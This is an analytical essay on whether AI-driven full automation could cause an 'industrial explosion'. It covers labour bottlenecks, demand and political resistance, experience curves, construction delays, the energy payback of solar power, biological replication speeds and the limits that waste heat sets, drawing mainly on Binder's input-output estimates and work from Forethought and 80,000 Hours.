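If making a product takes 20 kinds of work in fixed proportions and machines learn 19 of them, output can grow only as fast as people supply the twentieth, no matter how many machines there are. Economists call such a task a bottleneck, and bottlenecks are their main reason for expecting AI to raise growth less than its abilities suggest.

Binder replies that if machines can do 19 of 20 tasks, the freed workers could move to the last one. If machines can take over all but a fraction h of the hours people now work, the same workforce can support up to 1/h times today's output. With h at one twentieth, production could grow twentyfold, or 4.3 doublings. Binder expects that AI will probably have learned the remaining work by then.

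The reply assumes that almost anyone can do the remaining work. If output doubled every year, the share of the workforce doing that work would have to rise from 5 per cent to 10, 20, 40 and then 80 per cent. In the fourth year alone, two workers in five would have to change jobs. People might be able to move that quickly into carrying and sorting, but hardly into aligning the optics of a lithography machine. The limit also depends heavily on h, the share of work that stays human. If h were a fifth, output could grow only fivefold, or 2.3 doublings. After that, it could double again only if people halved the hours they spent on each unit.

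Heavy industry employs only a small part of today's workforce, which counts in Binder's favour. Steel production can double without machines replacing lawyers or babysitters, and people who leave offices and shops could take industrial jobs. The ceiling for physical production could therefore be higher than 1/h.

Many economists forecast much slower growth than any of this. The Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would add about 1 per cent to US GDP over a decade. Binder objects that this in effect assumes AI will stay at its 2023 abilities. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews the arguments for growth ten times faster than today's. One is that AI could bring back the increasing returns of earlier history, when the economy grew faster as it got larger. Much of the gap between the two forecasts comes from their assumptions about automation, since a calculation based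 on a few automated tasks can't show what would happen if machines did them all.

They also measure different things. Binder counts physical output and does not convert it into GDP, which weights each product by what people spend on it. If manufactured goods made up a fifth of spending and their output doubled in a year while all other output stayed the same, GDP would grow by about 15 per cent. If goods then fell in price until they made up only a twentieth of spending, another doubling would add less than 4 per cent. An industrial explosion could therefore raise GDP much less than it raised physical output.

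Sceptics also argue from history. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate about AI and growth, the sceptical speaker accepts that AI could be transformative but points out that earlier transformative technologies did not bring explosive growth. None of those technologies could do all the work needed to make more of itself, so we can learn little from them about full automation, but a good deal about partial automation, which has to come first.

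Slow adoption could stretch out that earlier period. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who debated the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo on Bankless (2025), regards AI as "normal technology", which would spread gradually, as electricity did. Binder answers that businesses would hire AI workers much as they hire skilled immigrants, without redesigning everything around them, and that people have adopted generative AI faster than they adopted the personal computer or the internet. Robots could spread more slowly than chatbots, though, because a machine such as a robot excavator would probably need a safety certificate, which a chatbot doesn't. A better answer is that an industrial explosion doesn't require every firm to adopt robots, because a few automated companies that reinvested their output could outgrow the rest, as long as they could buy what they needed from slower suppliers or make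 it themselves.

### Demand, permission and rivalry

Factories normally expand to meet demand, and people want only so many cars and other goods. Ordinary demand would still support growth for a while. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or a little over three doublings. It is less clear whether people could pay for those goods, since many would have lost their wages to machines. Growth beyond that would have to serve other purposes, such as an arms race.

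Political resistance could come earlier. Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* says an intense public backlash is certain, and notes that Rhode Island has already regulated self-checkout machines to protect jobs. A state willing to do that may well go further with robots that can replace most of its workforce.

Binder expects regulation to slow the process but not stop it. If one American state banned the robots, companies would build in a neighbouring state, and if the United States gave them up while China did not, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. Even a joint ban would have to bind every other country, and the rewards for breaking it would keep growing, so he expects that "someone would say yes". In his simplest model, a self-copying sector that started from nothing and received only 0.1 per cent of GDP each year would match the rest of the economy in about twelve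 years.

His claim that such an economy "could be built almost anywhere" is weaker, because the economy would need advanced chips, and making those requires machines from a single company. This bottleneck might slow an industrial explosion, and it would also give governments a way to control one, at least until someone built a second supply chain.

Rivalry matters so much because growth compounds. If two countries start at the same size and both double their production every year, a two-year head start gives the leader four times its rival's production. The advantage is smaller at the beginning, when doublings take longer. In the case with a half-year construction lag and half of output invested, the leader's energy output quadruples in 6.6 years. A rival two years behind has grown about 2.2-fold by then, so the leader produces less than twice as much energy.

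A country that builds faster can win back much of that lead. With an average construction lag of one year instead of half a year, the first doubling takes 5.8 years instead of 4.3, so a slow builder with a two-year head start loses a year and a half of it. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states might have a structural advantage here, and whether they could lose the race to AGI but still win industrial dominance. China's building times lend the idea some support, as does the wartime record, since governments achieved those rates partly by ordering whole industries to change what they made. But a democracy that feared a rival could give such orders too, as the United States did in the 1940s.

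A reader who reposted Forethought's interview with Binder on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion to be possible but "say very little about its likelihood". The criticism is fair, because input-output tables do not show when robots will be able to do maintenance work or what legislatures will allow. Binder concedes part of this. He writes that forecasts of slow growth may turn out to be right, but that they would then amount to forecasts that full automation will not happen.

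## How much faster later doublings could be, and what limits them

If technology did not improve, each factory would take as long to copy as the one before, and an automated economy would grow at a constant rate. If the first doubling took a year, the tenth would too. Binder expects the assumption of fixed technology to fail within a few doublings, because AI minds would by then vastly outnumber human ones and would invent better ways to make things. If machines took half as much equipment and material to build, the same factories could make twice as many, and the growth rate would double. A series of such improvements would make each doubling shorter than the last.

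### Learning by making

The cost of making a product usually falls by a steady fraction each time cumulative production doubles, a pattern called an experience curve. In Forethought's 2025 note, Davidson and Hadshar collect figures for how many of these doublings it takes to halve the cost. Hardware industries have needed 1 to 2.5, mostly electrical industries 2 to 5, and the economy as a whole about 3. Chemicals range from 1 to 10, and energy and farming from 2 to 10. Computer chips are a famous exception, at 0.2. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the robot stock will probably double between one and five times for each doubling of its growth rate.

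They have almost no evidence on robots themselves. Their one figure for robots, a single doubling, comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which gives no raw data. The figures for chips, farming and the whole economy measure cumulative research spending rather than units made, so they apply to robots only if robot research doubles whenever the robot stock does. Some industries have needed ten doublings, so a range that stops at five leaves out those that improved most slowly.

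Suppose that the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the three after that take nine months. The total,

3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 years,

never passes six years, however many doublings follow. No physical stock can double for ever, so the useful question is how short the doublings get before the stock runs out of room.

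Davidson and Hadshar put the ceiling at 10^14 robots, or more than 10,000 for every person alive. Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 2 × 10^17 watts, and 5 per cent of that could run 10^14 robots at 100 watts each, roughly what a human body uses. Manufacturers had made fewer than 100,000 humanoids when Davidson and Hadshar wrote, so the stock could grow a billionfold, or about 30 doublings. If the growth rate doubles after every three doublings of the stock, it doubles ten times, and the stock's doubling time falls from a year to about nine hours.

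This calculation extends the curve over nine orders of magnitude. Like the robot payback estimate, it treats robots as most of what an automated economy has to copy. But the growth rate can double only if buildings, machine tools and power stations get cheaper too. Davidson and Hadshar partly concede this, warning that one type of capital with a slower experience curve could hold back everything else.

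Ordinary industry also has less to gain from further learning, because it starts from a much larger base. The world already uses on the order of 10^13 watts, as Shulman noted in the 2024 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. If energy use grows in step with physical capital, industry reaches 10^16 watts after only ten doublings. The table shows the effect when the first doubling takes a year.

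| Stock doublings per doubling of the growth rate | Total time can never exceed | Doubling time after 30 doublings (robots) | Doubling time after 10 doublings (ordinary industry) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2 years | under a second | 9 hours |
| 3 | 6 years | 9 hours | 5 weeks |
| 5 | 10 years | 6 days | 3 months |
| 10 | 20 years | 6 to 7 weeks | 6 months |

The right-hand column is the better guide to the whole economy, and it suggests that doublings are more likely to take weeks or months than hours. Even the figures in this column are based on the assumption that only cost limits growth.

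A reader of the Forethought note argued that superintelligent AI would learn more from each doubling than human engineers have. That seems plausible for design work. But past industries also had decades to see bearings wear out and furnaces crack, and even a superintelligent AI would need six months to test whether a coating survives six months outdoors.

### Faster growth without new inventions

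In the third part of his series, Binder estimates how much faster an automated economy could grow using methods that already exist or once did. His central estimate is a growth rate between 1 and 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

The most certain gain comes from leaving out whatever only human workers need. An automated mine doesn't need offices, a payroll department, lunches or driver's cabs. With construction delays included, removing these brings the growth rate to 0.88 per year and the doubling time to a little over nine months.

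Cheaper, shorter-lived machines would also speed up doublings. In an economy that doubles every year, output grows more than a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine, so the machine provides nearly all of its service when it is a negligible part of the economy. It makes more sense to build a less durable machine and have it sooner. It is hard to say how much less durable machines could be. Binder had the AI model Claude estimate the limit for each type of equipment, and those estimates are not based on measurements.

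Binder also considers better management and more labour-intensive production. The best tenth of American factories produce at least 50 per cent more from the same inputs than the average factory, and he assumes AI could close about a third of the spread between good and bad plants. He estimates that robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8 per cent of the present wage, so it would pay to use more labour and less machinery. All four changes together give a growth rate of 1.28 to 1.41, or doubling in about six months.

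Older production methods can be used to check the last of these ideas against real factories. American industry has replaced workers with equipment for decades, which raised output per worker but also the capital needed per tonne of steel. As a result, the growth rate that the economy could reach with free labour has more than halved since 1947. Binder found 97 products that were comparable across input-output tables from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017, and used a computer program to choose the best year's method for each. In his calculation, a 1972 aluminium smelter comes with construction and law firms from the same year, but uses robots and chips made by 2017 methods.

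When Binder limits the program to products he could compare in physical units, such as tonnes or kilowatt-hours, and leaves out what people need, the economy doubles in a little over seven months. Allowing all 97 products, along with better management and cheaper machines, shortens this to between four and five months. The slow end of his range is better supported, because the fast end depends on inflation-adjusted dollar comparisons and the guesses about flimsier machines.

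These figures all assume that owners reinvest everything and that industry keeps today's mix of fuels. When Binder leaves out production for human needs but runs the economy on present-day solar power instead, the growth rate is only 0.48 per year even without construction delays, so doubling takes 17 months.

### Why delays start to dominate

At a one-year doubling time, waiting six months for a factory is a nuisance. At much shorter doubling times it becomes the main thing that holds growth back. Binder shows this with an economy of one industry, in which each unit of capital produces a units of new capital a year. If new capital starts work at once, the growth rate is simply

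g = a.

With a construction lag of τ years, it becomes

g = a · e^(−gτ).

The growth rate g is still close to productivity a when the delay τ is short compared with the doubling time. When the delay is long, g is roughly ln(aτ) / τ, so it rises only with the logarithm of productivity.

With a delay of half a year and *a* equal to 1, the economy doubles in about a year. Raising *a* to 100 would cut the doubling time to two and a half days if there were no delay, but with the delay it falls only to about six weeks. Doubling *a* again would then raise the growth rate by 18 per cent, while halving the delay would raise it by 65 per cent. The doublings in the earlier example would therefore take more than six years in total unless builders shortened their delays as fast as they cut their costs.

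Robots could shorten many delays by working day and night and using prefabricated parts, and Binder assumes that permits would take no time. Chemical processes are harder to speed up. Concrete has to harden, and a new furnace lining cracks if it heats up too quickly. An advanced chip takes about 90 days to make, which Binder assumes could fall to 30. Even then, output in an economy that doubled every week would grow almost twentyfold while one chip was being made.

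### The energy needed to make more energy

The fourth part of Binder's series allows for new technology and looks for a limit in physics. A power system has to produce at least as much energy as it takes to build another one. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 megajoules a day, its energy payback time is ten days. An economy that runs on such panels cannot grow faster than

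g = 1 / (energy payback time),

even if everything else is free. In this case that means 0.1 per day, or doubling in about seven days.

Present-day solar power is far slower. In Binder's input-output model of a fully electric economy, power generation takes about 1.6 years to make up for everything used to expand it, so the economy cannot double in less than about 13 months. No other industry he lists limits growth nearly as much. Shulman gave somewhat shorter times for the panels alone, about two thirds of a year for thin-film cells in equatorial deserts. He expected further progress to make it possible to double the energy supply in a month, since panel prices had already fallen from about $1,800 a watt in the 1950s to about $1. But prices also include wages and profits, so a fall in price doesn't show that the energy needed to make panels fell as much.

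Binder instead starts from the materials a solar panel needs. Most of a modern panel's mass helps it survive 25 years outdoors, and an economy that doubles every few months doesn't need panels that last that long. His design is a plastic film that lasts one year and weighs about as much per square metre as a bar of soap. Robots would unroll it on the ground and fix it with steel staples. Two thin layers of perovskite, a crystal that absorbs light very strongly, generate the current, and batteries made mostly of iron ore store power for the night. The whole system, including a 1,000-kilometre transmission line, takes about ten days to generate the energy used to make it. If making the materials used only the thermodynamic minimum of energy, it would take about three days.

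That still leaves out the factories. Fast growth raises their energy cost just as it raises their cost in money, because in an economy growing at rate g the average machine is only 1/g old. Binder's formula is

g · (E + C·g) = 1,

where E is the payback time with free factories and C measures the energy tied up in them. For the 1,000-kilometre design E is 10.4 days and C is 154 square days, which gives a growth rate of 0.054 per day and a doubling time of 13 days. Counting the time to build the factories brings it to 16 days. Across four designs, with up to twelve days of transport at every link in the supply chain, the shortest possible doubling time stays between about ten days and a month.

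The range depends on unproven technology. Perovskite cells of this kind have reached 28 per cent efficiency in laboratories, but nobody makes them at scale. The battery's catalyst has worked for hundreds of hours, but the design needs it to last a year. Claude also designed the lightweight factories. As a check, Binder replaced them with the capital that today's industries use and still got a doubling time of 32 days. Materials would soon become a problem, because the panels would exhaust known reserves of caesium and iodine at around 100 terawatts, a few doublings above present world power use. Seawater could supply more iodine, and Binder thinks a design without caesium should be possible.

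The limit of ten days to a month applies only to energy supply. Energy need not keep doubling times above a month, but the rest of the economy could. Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up. He is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, whose long supply chains are much harder to analyse from first principles. With present methods, even free energy would raise the economy's growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year.

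### What living things show

Living things already copy themselves faster than this. Shulman cites cyanobacteria, which can double in as little as 12 hours on sunlight, and duckweed, which takes a couple of days. Davidson and Hadshar chose examples with brains because a machine economy needs parts that can respond to their surroundings. Fruit fly populations can double in days. A female lays up to 100 eggs a day and the young mature in a week, so in theory one pair becomes about 200 adults in eight days. Rats, their more cautious example, take about six weeks to double.

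These cases show that no law of physics prevents complicated matter, including small nervous systems, from copying itself within days or weeks. They are much weaker evidence about factories. Flies and rats eat food that other organisms have grown, so their doubling times are like those of an assembly plant that receives finished parts, and don't include the time needed to double the mines and power stations that supply it. Cyanobacteria and duckweed start from sunlight and simple chemicals, but Binder points out that nothing like algae could generate electricity or carry energy over long distances. Davidson and Hadshar add that nobody can program fruit flies to build other things.

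Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman for 80,000 Hours, also raised the difficulty that larger and more complex organisms copy themselves more slowly, with human populations growing by only about 4 per cent a year. Shulman accepted the trend but attributed much of it to food and learning. Farmed chickens with unlimited feed grow very large in six weeks, and a computer can copy a trained AI in full, so the copies don't have to learn from scratch. The second point is stronger, because the chickens show only how fast an animal can grow when a farm supplies its feed, and an industrial economy would also have to double its equivalent of the farm.

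Davidson and Hadshar call days or weeks an "upper bound" on the speed of robot doublings. A reader objected that it should be a lower bound, because evolution doesn't find the best possible design and a superintelligence could probably do better. The reader is right that the existence of fast-copying organisms doesn't rule out faster copying, but it also doesn't guarantee that industry can match them, since no organism makes everything an industrial economy has to make.

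### Very small machines and waste heat

Making machines smaller is one way to bring industry closer to biological speeds. An engineer who commented on Binder's series estimated that most industrial processes run N times faster when everything is N times smaller, with exceptions such as ovens and electric motors. He estimated that a self-copying machine shop shrunk fivefold would double in about five weeks. The small shop could copy itself many times and then build full-sized goods.

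Nanotechnology takes this to the scale of molecules. Several readers of the Forethought note thought a superintelligence might reach this stage early and skip most of the large robots. No general-purpose system of this kind exists outside biology, so its timing is a guess. Binder argues that a system that stored power overnight and sent it across a continent would still need batteries and conductors, and would still take weeks to double. If it did everything on the spot, the thickness of the solar panels would become the limit, and he cannot rule out energy supply doubling in several days.

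Waste heat limits how much industry the Earth can support, however fast the machines copy themselves. Almost all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat, and Shulman considers this the hardest limit to engineer around. If nuclear or fusion plants added 10^16 watts, the planet would have to radiate about 7 per cent more heat, which by a simple calculation would warm it by four or five degrees Celsius. Solar power adds less heat, because most of the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway, but it needs a large area. Binder's panels would produce only about 6 × 10^15 watts if they covered all the land on Earth.

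10^16 watts is about ten doublings from today's energy use. Getting there would take ten years at one doubling a year, or ten months at one a month. Shulman expects industry to then move into space, where the rest of the solar system offers about two billion times as much sunlight and capacity to shed heat as Earth does.
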